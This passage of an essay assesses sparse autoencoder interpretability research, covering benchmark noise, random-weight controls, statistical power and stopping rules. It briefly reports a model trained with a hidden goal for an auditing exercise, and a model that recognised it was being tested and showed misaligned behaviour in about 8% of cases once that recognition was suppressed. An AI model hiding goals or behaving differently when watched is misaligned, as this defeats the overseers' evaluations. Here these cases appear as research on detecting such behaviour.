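Peng and colleagues list several similar uses. Researchers comparing two versions of a model found that the larger one was better at archaic spelling. Others examined the human preferences used to train chatbots and found that people often preferred toxic replies. In December 2025 Smith and Nanda, who had signed the decision to scale back, co-wrote a toolkit for analysing text with SAEs.

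In another line of work, researchers traced how a model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested the model had planned its rhyme. Experiments that changed the model's internal activity supported this. The researchers used transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that predict a later layer's output instead of reconstructing the same activation.

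The evidence from model auditing is more mixed. In a 2025 exercise, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked other researchers to find it. SAEs helped them do so. But Marks notes that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline. Google DeepMind adds that the participants had access to training data with some obviously suspicious documents, which a real auditor might not have.

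Simpler methods have continued to outperform SAEs when auditors already know what they're looking for. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's alignment tests showed no misaligned behavior, apparently because the model often recognized that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed this recognition by steering, misaligned behavior appeared in about 8% of cases. According to Google DeepMind's retrospective, the best steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not produce a better one.

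Probing itself offers at least one counterexample. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that detect personal information in conversations with an AI agent. When probes trained on artificial examples were used on real ones, those based on SAEs did much better than the others. Smith and colleagues had hoped to find this kind of advantage. Goodfire is an interpretability company reporting on its own project, and Google DeepMind points out that the SAE probe lost when the data were only in English. Even so, Goodfire's result suggests that the finding on harmful intent doesn't extend to every concept.

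### Whether the decision has held up

The team reviewed its decision after nine months and kept to it. Later evidence mostly supports that choice. SAEs have proved most useful for exploration, as the team had expected, and simple probes and steering remain strong choices for known concepts. The main reason to doubt the decision is that some of the defects in SAEs may be easier to fix than they looked in early 2025.

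*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes one such defect. In many models, a few extremely large values cause most of the variation in the activations to lie along a single direction. SAEs from different training runs rebuild this direction from different sets of features, and those features look like the most important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run.

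The same direction makes the usual accuracy score misleading. Let *w* be its share of the total variation, and suppose the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly. Then

error over everything ≈ (1 − *w*) × error on the rest.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, a single direction accounted for about 99.9% of the variation (*w*). The SAE explained 99.96% of all the variation but missed 33% of what lay outside that direction. This supports the DeepMind team's regret about judging its progress by reconstruction scores.

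Delisle and Tan's repair is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the 50 most important features that recur in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Many less important features remained unstable, since only 44–68% of all features recurred. Putting the SAE's output back into the model also did up to 44% less damage. But Gemma 2 models were the least affected of those tested, and both probing studies relied mainly on Gemma 2 9B, so the repair probably wouldn't have changed those studies' results.

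Two papers from 2026 disagree about how deep the problems go. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that random baselines stayed competitive with a fully trained SAE on four common measures, so good scores may not show that an SAE has learned anything meaningful. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* argues that researchers shouldn't abandon sparse features just because linear probes beat SAEs on unfamiliar data. In a toy example, SAEs failed on a combination of concepts missing from the training data, even with full supervision. Sparse coding, an older approach that solves a separate optimization problem for each input, recovered the concepts. Linear probes can also fail on new combinations when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. If this holds in real language models, the team was right to put less effort into SAEs, but sparse features could still prove useful if researchers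 find them by another method.

The harmful-intent test can still serve as a benchmark, which the team had counted as a benefit even if SAEs lost. The SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 include the chat training that closed half the gap with linear probes in 2025, as well as fixes the earlier SAEs lacked. Running the test on them, against a linear probe built with equal care, would take little effort and would show whether the rest of the gap has closed.

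## Whether the measurement could have detected a success

A failed test counts against a technique only if a working technique would probably have passed it. Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent met this condition, because an ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the same data. Researchers have less reason to trust the benchmarks they use to compare SAEs. An audit in May 2026 found that most of these benchmarks couldn't reliably tell similar SAEs apart, and that two often gave an SAE lower scores the longer it trained.

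### Power and equivalence

Suppose a filter catches 80% of harmful requests, and a new technique would raise this to 85%. A team tests the filter with and without the technique, on 100 harmful requests each, and looks for a statistically significant difference, one that chance would produce less than 5% of the time if the technique had no effect. The team has only about a 15% chance of finding one. With 1,000 requests per version, the chance rises to about 84%.

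This probability is the test's statistical power, the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. The smallest detectable difference is the smallest one the test would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%. In this example it is about 13 points with 100 requests and just under 5 points with 1,000. If the team runs the test with 100 requests and finds no difference, the technique probably doesn't make a 15-point difference, but the team has learned very little about whether it makes a 5-point difference.

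People often read "no significant difference" as "no difference". An equivalence test checks the second claim directly. The team first picks a margin, the largest difference that it would be happy to ignore, say 5 points. It then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference, and calls the versions equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5. (The interval is 90% because the method combines two tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.)

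Suppose a team will call two versions of a technique equivalent if their catch rates differ by less than 5 percentage points. If the old version catches 82 of 100 requests and the new one catches 83, the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +10 points, so the team can't call them equivalent. If they catch 820 and 830 of 1,000, the interval runs from about −2 to +4 points, and the team can. The team has to choose the margin before it sees the results, because any two methods are equivalent if the margin is wide enough.

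### How much a score varies by chance

SAEBench is the standard collection of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran SAEBench's main quality measures five times each on one of Google's public SAEs. Only the random seed changed between runs, so any variation in the scores was noise from the benchmark.

Let *s* be the standard deviation of the five scores. If a researcher scores two equally good SAEs once each, both scores vary, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of *s*√2. If *s* were known exactly, 95% of chance differences would be smaller than 1.96 × *s*√2. Five runs give only a rough estimate of *s*, so Chanin uses a larger multiplier, *t* ≈ 2.78, from a statistical table for samples of this size:

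threshold = *t* × *s*√2 ≈ 3.93*s*.

A gap below the threshold could easily be noise. The thresholds differ greatly between measures:

| Measure | What it tests | Average score | *s* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, one feature | How well a single SAE feature detects a concept | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, one feature | The same | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
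| Probing on 5 datasets, five features | How well five features together detect a concept | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Interpretability | Whether a language model can predict from a short description when a feature will be active | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR), ten features | Whether removing features cures a probe of a bias | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), fifty features | Whether removing features damages one probe and spares others | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

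For TPP, the threshold is almost as large as the score itself. One-feature probing is about nine times less noisy with the 113 datasets from the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues than with SAEBench's original five. This is partly because there are more datasets and partly because the newer version also tunes each probe by cross-validation.

The threshold on the five-dataset measure is 0.035, but the real difference between two SAEs has to be about 0.046 to be detected with 80% power, assuming *s* is accurate. If the real difference is 0.035, noise will push the observed gap below the threshold about half the time.

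Averaging *S* runs per SAE lowers the threshold to *t* × *s*√(2/*S*), and *t* also shrinks as *S* grows. The threshold is about 2.3*s* for three runs and 1.5*s* for five. The paper gives 1.6*s* and 1.0*s*, apparently because it omits the √2, so anyone who uses its figures will mistake some noise for progress. More runs of this kind also don't reduce the variation from SAE training, where a different seed produces a different SAE.

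### Two metrics that fall as training continues

SCR and TPP have a worse problem than noise. For SCR, researchers train a probe to recognise a profession from deliberately biased examples, such as a set where every doctor is a man, so the probe may learn to detect gender instead. They then remove the SAE features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. For TPP, they train probes for several professions, remove the features that matter most to one probe, and check whether that probe loses more accuracy than the others.

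Chanin trained four SAEs of quite different designs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them repeatedly during training. With 50 or more features removed, both benchmark scores fell as training went on for all four SAEs. At SCR's standard setting of ten features, the SCR score fell for two. A researcher who relied on these scores would conclude that the SAEs were better near the start of training.

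The other measures mostly improved with more training, which suggests that the training didn't really make the SAE worse. Chanin also tested SCR and TPP in a setting where the right answer was known.

### Known-good and known-bad controls

A medical laboratory checks a test on samples known to contain the disease, called positive controls, and on samples known not to, called negative controls. If the test comes back negative for both, we can't learn anything from its result for a new patient.

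Since nobody knows a language model's true features, Chanin used a synthetic model that generates activations from 16,384 known features. He trained 35 SAEs on it, five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and measured how closely each SAE's features matched the true ones. The positive control was an oracle, a perfect SAE built from the true features. The negative controls were SAEs with random weights or with their parts shuffled.

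The oracle scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR. With ten features, however, SCR scores put the trained SAEs in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.65 with true quality (1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order). With 500 features, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. For TPP with ten features, the correlation was −0.03.

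Probing did much better, and with 16 features its correlation with true quality was above 0.8 on tasks that combined several of the true features. But on tasks about a single feature, almost every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Accuracy can't go much above 0.99, so a large improvement in true quality would barely have raised the score on those tasks.

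Chanin also made two negative controls from a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B. An SAE's encoder calculates how active each feature is. Its decoder stores a direction for each feature and adds together the directions of the active features to rebuild the model's activations. One control kept the encoder and shuffled the directions in the decoder, so that every feature had the wrong direction. The other had random weights throughout, adjusted so that the usual number of features were active.

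| Measure | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Editing facts (RAVEL) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, ten features | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder did not change the probing or interpretability scores, because both use only the encoder. So neither score could detect an improvement to the decoder. SCR passed this check, despite its other failures.

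The random SAE has learned nothing, but it scores 0.744 on probing. Since guessing gives about 0.5, that score could be mistaken for that of a mediocre SAE that has learned something. The useful part of the scale is the 0.11 between the random and trained SAEs' scores.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

Researchers usually compare SAEs that differ in one or two details. To imitate such a comparison, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, a design in which smaller subsets of the features must also reconstruct the activations. The versions differed only in how many subset sizes each training step used. He trained each version with three random seeds and scored it at nine points during training.

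He then split the variation in each score into three parts, one for the differences between versions (*V*₁), one for the training seed (*V*₂) and one for fluctuations during a single training run (*V*₃). The share that reflects a difference between versions is

*V*₁ / (*V*₁ + *V*₂ + *V*₃).

In simulations with pure noise, this share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials. On the real data, it exceeded 0.20 for only 7 of the 34 metrics. Four of these measure how well the SAE reconstructs activations or how many of its features are in use. The other three were probing on 113 datasets with one feature, the same probing with five features, and one of the RAVEL scores. For one-feature probing on the original five datasets, the share was 0.05, while the training seed accounted for 0.71. If a team had trained each version once and picked the one with the best score, its choice would have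 depended mostly on the seed.

Chanin concludes that the benchmarks aren't sensitive enough to guide most choices of SAE hyperparameters. This is probably right, but the experiment can't fully establish it, because nobody knows how much the four versions differ in quality. If they are equally good at everything except reconstruction, a probing benchmark that finds no difference between them is correct. A better test of sensitivity would use SAEs with a known difference in quality, such as a good SAE with 5% of its features deliberately damaged.

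In an earlier comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement across eight SAE designs. We can take this as evidence that the designs hadn't improved only if we know how large an improvement the comparison could have detected. In their favour, the benchmark based on their datasets was the most reliable one in Chanin's audit.

### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used a different kind of control. The team set part of an SAE to random values, froze that part, and trained the rest, rather than breaking a finished SAE. They reasoned that if training helps an SAE find meaningful features, a fully trained SAE should do much better than one whose features are partly random.

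The team tried three versions. In one, the decoder's directions were random and stayed fixed. In another, the encoder was random, so chance determined what each feature responds to, and training set only the activation thresholds and the decoder. The "soft-frozen" version let the decoder's directions move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

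According to the abstract, the random versions match fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for one-feature probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. But no single version achieved all of these. For one common design, called BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

| SAE | Variation in activations explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing facts |
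|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The probing figure in the abstract comes from the frozen decoder, and the editing figure comes from the soft-frozen one. The team also tried two ways of drawing the random values for the frozen parts and used whichever did better. Picking the best of several baselines for each measure raises the baseline score and makes the gap look smaller, just as the best of a hundred tuning trials beats the best of five.

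Chanin's shuffled control makes the frozen decoder's probing score less surprising. Probing doesn't use the decoder, and the frozen-decoder version had a fully trainable encoder. Its score shows that an encoder can learn useful features while the decoder's directions stay random, but not whether the directions in an ordinary SAE are meaningful. Editing does use the decoder, and the frozen version did much worse at it than the trained one.

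The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds, because it had plenty of room to learn. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point and still reach 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, nearly every true feature is almost at right angles to a random start, with a typical similarity of about 0.02. The team calculates that a random direction has almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with any particular true feature, and infers that this SAE succeeds through "vanishingly small adjustments", but moving from 0.02 to 0.6 is a large adjustment.

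### Whether the gap of 0.03 is real

We can compare the one-feature probing gap, 0.721 against 0.692, with Chanin's threshold of 0.035 because both papers used SAEBench's one-feature accuracy on five datasets, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs were different but similar in size, with about 74,000 and 65,000 features.

The gap of 0.029 is below the threshold of 0.035, so benchmark noise alone could explain it if each SAE had been scored only once. If the real difference were 0.03, a single comparison would show a gap above the threshold only about a third of the time.

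However, 0.035 comes from the noisiest of the four public SAEs that Chanin tested. The same formula gives 0.012 to 0.024 for the other three, and the gap exceeds all three values. The threshold also leaves out variation between training runs, which matters when the claim is about a training method rather than a particular SAE.

Over three runs, the team reported a standard deviation of 0.026 for the trained SAE and 0.014 for the frozen decoder. With so few runs and so much variation, the gap would need to be about 0.047 to be significant, so the observed gap of 0.029 isn't. But the 90% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.007 to 0.065, so the data are consistent with no difference and also with a trained SAE that is six points better. If the equivalence margin were 0.02, the data would not show that the two are equivalent, and "match" would be too strong.

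The rest of the paper's data suggest that the difference is real. The team compared trained and frozen SAEs in 30 cases, covering two models, three layers and two designs. The trained SAE had the higher one-feature score in all 30, and 21 of the differences were significant. The 30 results aren't all independent, because they come from only six sets of trained SAEs, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, even the best frozen version scored 0.048 below the trained SAE for one design and 0.077 below it for the other.

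Five-feature probing is less noisy and also separates them better. By the same calculation, the gap at layer 12 needed to be about 0.046, and it was 0.052. The other two frozen versions scored 0.723 and 0.731, no better than the 0.744 that Chanin's fully random SAE got on a smaller set of datasets. So two of the three frozen SAEs may have been close to the bottom of the useful range on this measure.

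The interpretability gap of 0.03 is harder to judge. It is above Chanin's threshold of 0.016, but that threshold comes from describing 1,000 features per SAE, and the frozen-SAE study described only 200. When Chanin used 200, the standard deviation rose to 0.010, which raises the threshold to at least 0.04. The two teams also scored the descriptions differently, so the comparison is only rough.

### The metric, the SAEs or both

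If a partly random SAE scores nearly as well as a fully trained one, we can't tell why from the scores alone. The metric may be unable to distinguish good features from bad ones. The fully trained SAE's features may be little better than random. Or the partly random SAE may have learned good features with the parts that were free to train.

The editing results contain a useful accidental control. RAVEL tests whether an edit changes one fact in the model, such as which country Paris is in, and whether it leaves other facts unchanged, such as the language spoken there. The score averages the two tests. An edit that does nothing fails the first and gets nearly full marks on the second, so it should score about 0.5.

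On Llama, one of the frozen SAEs was completely broken. It explained none of the variation in the activations, and its probing accuracy was exactly 0.5. Yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. On this model the whole range from a dead SAE to a trained one was about 0.04, so a near-match there says almost nothing about either kind of SAE. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where the trained SAE scored 0.720, the measure had more room to show a difference. The frozen decoder's 0.554 was then only slightly better than doing nothing, while the soft-frozen version really did match the trained one. (An edit can also score below 0.5 if it damages the other facts, as Chanin's controls did.)

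Another study suggests that one-feature probing misses large changes in what an SAE has learned. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on activations from between 5 million and 500 million tokens. The one-feature probing scores barely changed, and SAEs trained on less data sometimes scored higher. But only 2% of the features in the 5-million-token SAE, and 29% in the 50-million-token SAE, closely matched a feature in the 500-million-token SAE.

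A match with an SAE trained on more data doesn't prove that a feature is right. Chanin cites earlier work in which only about 30% of features recurred when researchers retrained an SAE on the same data from a different seed. This is a problem for the SAEs as well as for the metric, since at most one of two conflicting lists of features can be the model's true list.

The evidence therefore counts against both, but more strongly on some measures than others. The editing score on Llama is nearly useless for this purpose. Probing follows true quality fairly well in Chanin's synthetic tests but reaches its ceiling early. It shows a real advantage for trained SAEs when researchers use more features or more runs, though the advantage is smaller than one would hope if training had found the model's own concepts. The frozen-SAE team says it is calling for stricter evaluation and that its work is "not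 a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm".

### Recovering features that researchers planted

The same team also tested SAEs on synthetic data, where it could count how many of the true features the SAEs found. The true features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was a sum of about 20 of them. The team counted a true feature as recovered if some SAE feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

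The abstract of the paper's first version, from February 2026, said that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features while explaining 71% of the variation in the data. These figures are for the BatchTopK design when some features were much more common than others, as in real text. Another design, JumpReLU, recovered 7%. In a simpler setting where all features were equally common, each design found 3 of the 3,200 features. The team concluded that SAEs fail at their core task.

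An appendix gave results for two more designs, and a later version of the paper treats all four together. One of the four, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features in the simpler setting and 43% in the harder one.

| Design | Equally common features | Unequally common features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.1% | 7% |

The TopK result is a positive control. It shows that the simpler task was solvable and that the measure could detect a success, so the other designs' failures are better evidence about those designs. It also refutes the general claim that SAEs can't recover features even in the simplest case. A team that had tested only BatchTopK and JumpReLU could not have known this.

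The team discounts TopK's success as a product of the artificial setting, because on real activations TopK with frozen parts came close to fully trained TopK, and the other designs showed the same pattern. That is a fair reason not to expect 99.9% recovery from a language model. But the 43% is still nearly five times the figure in the abstract, and it comes from the more realistic of the two settings.

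### Whether shared hyperparameters affected the result

TopK and BatchTopK are nearly the same. TopK keeps a fixed number of features active for every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch, so some inputs can use more features than others. The number of active features varies in the synthetic data, which should if anything suit BatchTopK. When such a small change takes recovery from 99.9% to 0.1%, the training settings are a plausible cause. For example, the learning rate may have been suitable for TopK but not for BatchTopK. Tuning BatchTopK separately on this task would show whether the settings were responsible, and it would take little compute because the networks are tiny.

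In the language-model experiments, the team trained all the SAEs with the same starting values, data order and hyperparameters, including a learning rate of 0.0002, "to ensure a fair comparison". As with the unlearning methods that shared a learning rate, these settings may have suited some SAEs better than others, though it isn't obvious which.

If the learning rate was too low for the fully trained SAE, its features would have stayed close to their random starting values, and it would have resembled the frozen versions. One of the team's observations fits this explanation. After 5% of training, most of the decoder directions in one JumpReLU SAE were still close to where they had started, although the SAE already explained 80% of the variation, compared with 86% at the end. The team reads this as a sign that SAEs generally learn by making small adjustments to random features, but a low learning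 rate would produce much the same pattern.

The shared learning rate could equally have held back the frozen SAEs. With half of the network fixed, the other half may need larger steps, in which case tuning each version separately would narrow the gap and strengthen the team's argument. Testing this requires training each version at several learning rates and choosing the best one on held-out data. Until someone does that, the near-match applies to SAEs trained with these settings, and it is uncertain how strongly it counts against SAEs in general.

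Results added later to the paper hint that settings matter. The team ran its four designs with the same hyperparameters on the synthetic model that Chanin used, and TopK again did best. With 20 active features, its average similarity to the true features was 0.64, compared with 0.32 for BatchTopK. Chanin followed the benchmark's recommended settings, and all 35 of his trained SAEs, including the BatchTopK ones, scored at least 0.56. The two papers calculate similarity differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they are far enough apart to justify checking the settings.

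### SAEs trained on random networks

The experiments described so far put random values into the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) put them into the language model instead. They trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A random copy can't do anything useful with text, so it has no learned concepts for an SAE to find.

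For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 features, then used them to judge whether highlighted words in new texts activated each feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped.

The team included a negative control to check that the scores could be low. They fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so the same word had a different input each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. So the metric distinguishes structure from noise, but the model need not have learned that structure. A random network also turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature for "Tuesday" even if the network has learned nothing about days.

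This is a milder criticism of SAEs than the frozen-SAE study's. An SAE that finds word-level features in a random network may be describing that network correctly, but a high interpretability score doesn't prove that the SAE has uncovered the model's reasoning. The paper's title changed in the same direction, from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* in an early version to one about the metrics.

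The overlap isn't universal. In Anthropic's 2023 study of single-layer networks, interpretability scores clearly separated trained networks from random ones, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models. In a 2024 study of networks that process chess games, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap's team suggests that chess is different because useful ideas in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, don't correspond to rare individual symbols, while many ideas in language correspond to rare words.

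The team did find a simple measure that separated trained networks from random ones. It measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In random networks, most features responded to only one or a few words at every layer. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the model combines words into more abstract ideas. But the noise control had the widest spread of all, so a wide spread indicates abstraction only when the feature's description also predicts its activity well.

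## How much failure justifies stopping

A technique that works can still fail a fair test, so each failure should lower a team's confidence without proving that the technique doesn't work. Whether to stop depends on how confident the team still is and what else it could do with its time.

### What one failure is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the technique works. Let *m* be the chance that a working technique fails the test, and *u* the chance that a useless one does. After a failure, the probability that the technique works is

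*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*u*).

Suppose the team starts with a 50% probability that the technique works, and a useless technique fails the test 95% of the time, passing only by luck. In a fair test, a working technique still fails 30% of the time, so one failure lowers the probability that the technique works to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.475), or 24%. In a poorly tuned test, a working technique might fail 67% of the time, which is the chance that twenty randomly chosen settings all fail when 2% of settings work. One failure in that test lowers the probability only to 41%.

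Researchers' initial confidence in the technique also matters. A fair failure that lowers one researcher's confidence from 80% to 56% would lower a more sceptical colleague's from 20% to 7%. They can agree about every detail of the experiment and still reasonably disagree about whether to continue.

### When failures repeat

The effect of repeated failures is easier to calculate using odds. A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and each independent failure multiplies the odds by *m*/*u*, which is 0.32 for the fair test and 0.71 for the poorly tuned one. Three failures therefore lower the probability to about 3% if the tests were fair, but only to 26% if they were poorly tuned.

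This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make a working technique more likely to fail again. Often the failures share a cause. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the search space every team uses leaves out the good settings, in which case a working technique always fails. Otherwise, it fails each test independently one time in eight. A working technique still fails a single test 30% of the time, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But its chance of failing three in a row is about 20%, compared with 2.7% for independent tests, so after three failures the probability that the technique works is 19% instead of 3%.

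A fourth test in the same search space would add almost nothing, because if the technique works, the first three tests almost certainly failed because that space left out the good settings. A fourth test in a space known to include any good settings that exist would be far more informative. If the technique failed that test, the probability that it works would drop to 3%.

The negative SAE results from early 2025 may partly share causes, since AxBench and both probing studies relied mainly on Gemma 2 models. But the studies covered different tasks, so together they are stronger evidence than one failure, though weaker than three independent ones.

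### The value of another round

A low probability isn't enough reason to stop. A 3% chance of a reliable lie detector for AI systems might be worth a month's work, while a 40% chance of a slightly better filter might not be. Let *V* be the value of finding out that the technique works, and *c* the value of the best other use of the same effort. A round of testing finds a working technique with probability 1 − *m*, so another round is worth running if

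*p*(1 − *m*)*V* > *c*.

With the numbers from the example, and independent failures, the left-hand side falls as follows:

| Failures so far | Fair test: chance that it works | Fair test: value of next round | Poorly tuned test: chance that it works | Poorly tuned test: value of next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 35% of *V* | 50% | 17% of *V* |
| 1 | 24% | 17% of *V* | 41% | 14% of *V* |
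| 2 | 9% | 6% of *V* | 33% | 11% of *V* |
| 3 | 3% | 2% of *V* | 26% | 9% of *V* |

Suppose *V* is ten times *c*, so a round has to be worth at least 10% of *V* to justify running it. A team with a fair test stops after two failures, when the technique has a 9% chance of working. A team with a poorly tuned test stops after three, when the technique still has a 26% chance of working, so it does more work and makes a worse decision.

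That team would do better to improve its test. After three failures in poorly tuned rounds, a fair round is worth 18% of *V*, about twice as much as another poorly tuned one, so it would be the better choice even if it took nearly twice the resources.

If every round is like the last, each failure makes the next round worth less, so a team only needs to consider whether the next round is worth running. The exception is a round that improves later ones, for instance by exposing a bug, which can be worth running even if it has no chance of succeeding itself.

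The same arithmetic applies to a late success. If a technique passes a fair test after three fair failures, the probability that it works rises only to about 31%, because a useless technique passes one test in twenty and the team already had good reason to think this one was useless. A team that stops testing at its first good score after a run of bad ones will often be relying on a lucky result.

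Google DeepMind's decision to scale back SAE research rested on a rough comparison of this kind.

### Futility rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers face the same choice when a drug looks disappointing halfway through a trial. If they continue, they expose more patients to a treatment that may be useless, but if they stop, they may lose one that works. Many trials therefore include a futility rule, a criterion for stopping if success has become too unlikely.

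The usual measure is conditional power, the probability that the trial will end with a statistically significant result, given the data so far and an assumption about the data still to come. Let *t* be the share of the data already collected, *e* the effect seen so far and *d* the effect assumed for the rest. Express both effects as the average test statistic that a full trial would give, where 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance. Then

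conditional power = 1 − Φ([1.96 − *te* − (1 − *t*)*d*] / √(1 − *t*)),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*.

Suppose a trial is planned with 80% power, so the expected effect is 2.8 on this scale, but halfway through the effect is only a quarter of that, or 0.7. If the investigators assume that the current trend will continue, *d* is 0.7 and the conditional power is about 4%. If they still believe the effect they originally planned for, *d* is 2.8 and the conditional power is about 38%. The typical cut-off is 10–15%, so the same data justify stopping under the first assumption and continuing under the second.

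Walter, Han and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early*, examined 52 trials that investigators had stopped for futility. For 25 of these, they could calculate conditional power, the chance that the trial would have succeeded if it had continued. That chance was below 15% in 23 trials if the current trend continued, but in only 8 if the treatment worked as well as originally assumed. Under the original assumption, 6 trials had a better than even chance of success. In 58% of the 52 trials, the investigators had set no stopping criteria in advance, and two-thirds of the reports claimed futility without giving any statistics.

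Walter and colleagues also note that trials stopped for futility tend to underestimate the treatment's effect, since a run of bad luck makes stopping more likely. This is the reverse of the best-of-*n* effect, so a technique's last score before a team gives up on it is likely to understate how well it works. They warn of a "freezing" effect as well, in which stopping early for futility discourages others from running the trial that could correct the estimate.

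Raising the cut-off stops more trials that would fail, but it also risks stopping some that would succeed. *An investigation of the impact of futility analysis in publicly funded trials* applied different cut-offs to past trials. A check after 60% of patients with a cut-off of 30% would have stopped 3 of the 19 unsuccessful trials and none of the 6 successful ones. A cut-off of 40% at the same point would have stopped 7 unsuccessful trials and 1 successful one. A check at the halfway point would have stopped no trials at either cut-off.

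A futility rule can also go wrong when the treatment changes during the trial. In March 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped two trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after a futility analysis, but it reversed its position later that year. According to Alzforum, a news site on Alzheimer's research, Biogen said the analysis had not properly allowed for two late protocol changes that put more patients on the highest dose. With more data, one trial was positive, but NeurologyLive's *Aducanumab Heads to the FDA After Biogen Analysis Proves Positive* reports that in the other, identically designed trial, patients on the drug did worse on the main measure than those on placebo.

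The dose in this case is much like a hyperparameter. If early patients received too little of the drug, their results were a poor basis for forecasting how later patients would do. That is a good objection to the futility analysis, but much weaker evidence that the drug worked, because Biogen offered the explanation after seeing the results and one of the two trials still failed.

Safety researchers can't adopt these rules unchanged. A trial usually tests one fixed treatment on a planned number of patients, while a team tuning a technique changes it after every round and could always run another. The team can still write down its cut-off beforehand, along with its assumptions about future rounds. An advocate who expects the next setting to do far better than the last ten is relying on the equivalent of a trial's original design assumption, and should be able to justify that expectation.

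### Blaming the settings

Biogen's defence relies on the fact that a failed test doesn't show which assumption was wrong. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906, and in 1951 the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine extended it to knowledge in general. Quine argued that people can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

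Neither Duhem nor Quine gives a rule for when to stop. Duhem thought that scientists' good sense would eventually settle such disputes, but he did not reduce good sense to a procedure. On Quine's view, an advocate of a failing technique can always blame something other than the technique.

Some choices of what to blame are still more reasonable than others. Suppose a team is 80% confident that a technique works and 40% confident that its settings are suitable. For simplicity, assume that the technique passes the test if both are true and fails otherwise. After a failure, the team should be 71% confident in the technique and only 12% confident in the settings, so it is right to blame the settings. If the team had started out 95% confident in the settings, the same failure should have lowered its confidence in the technique from 80% to 17%.

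A team can work out how much of a failure to blame on the technique and how much on the settings if it wrote down its confidence in the settings before the test. An advocate who was sure of the learning rate before the test can't reasonably call it the obvious cause of a bad score afterward unless something other than the score has changed their mind. If the team has only 12% confidence in the settings, the sensible next step is to try others.

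### Whether Lakatos and Laudan give a stopping rule

Lakatos, who judged research programmes by their record, thought researchers should protect a programme's core from early refutations by changing the auxiliary assumptions. He called this the negative heuristic. The positive heuristic is the programme's plan for what to change and investigate next. If a programme has no such plan and its supporters only patch it after each failure, it is probably degenerating.

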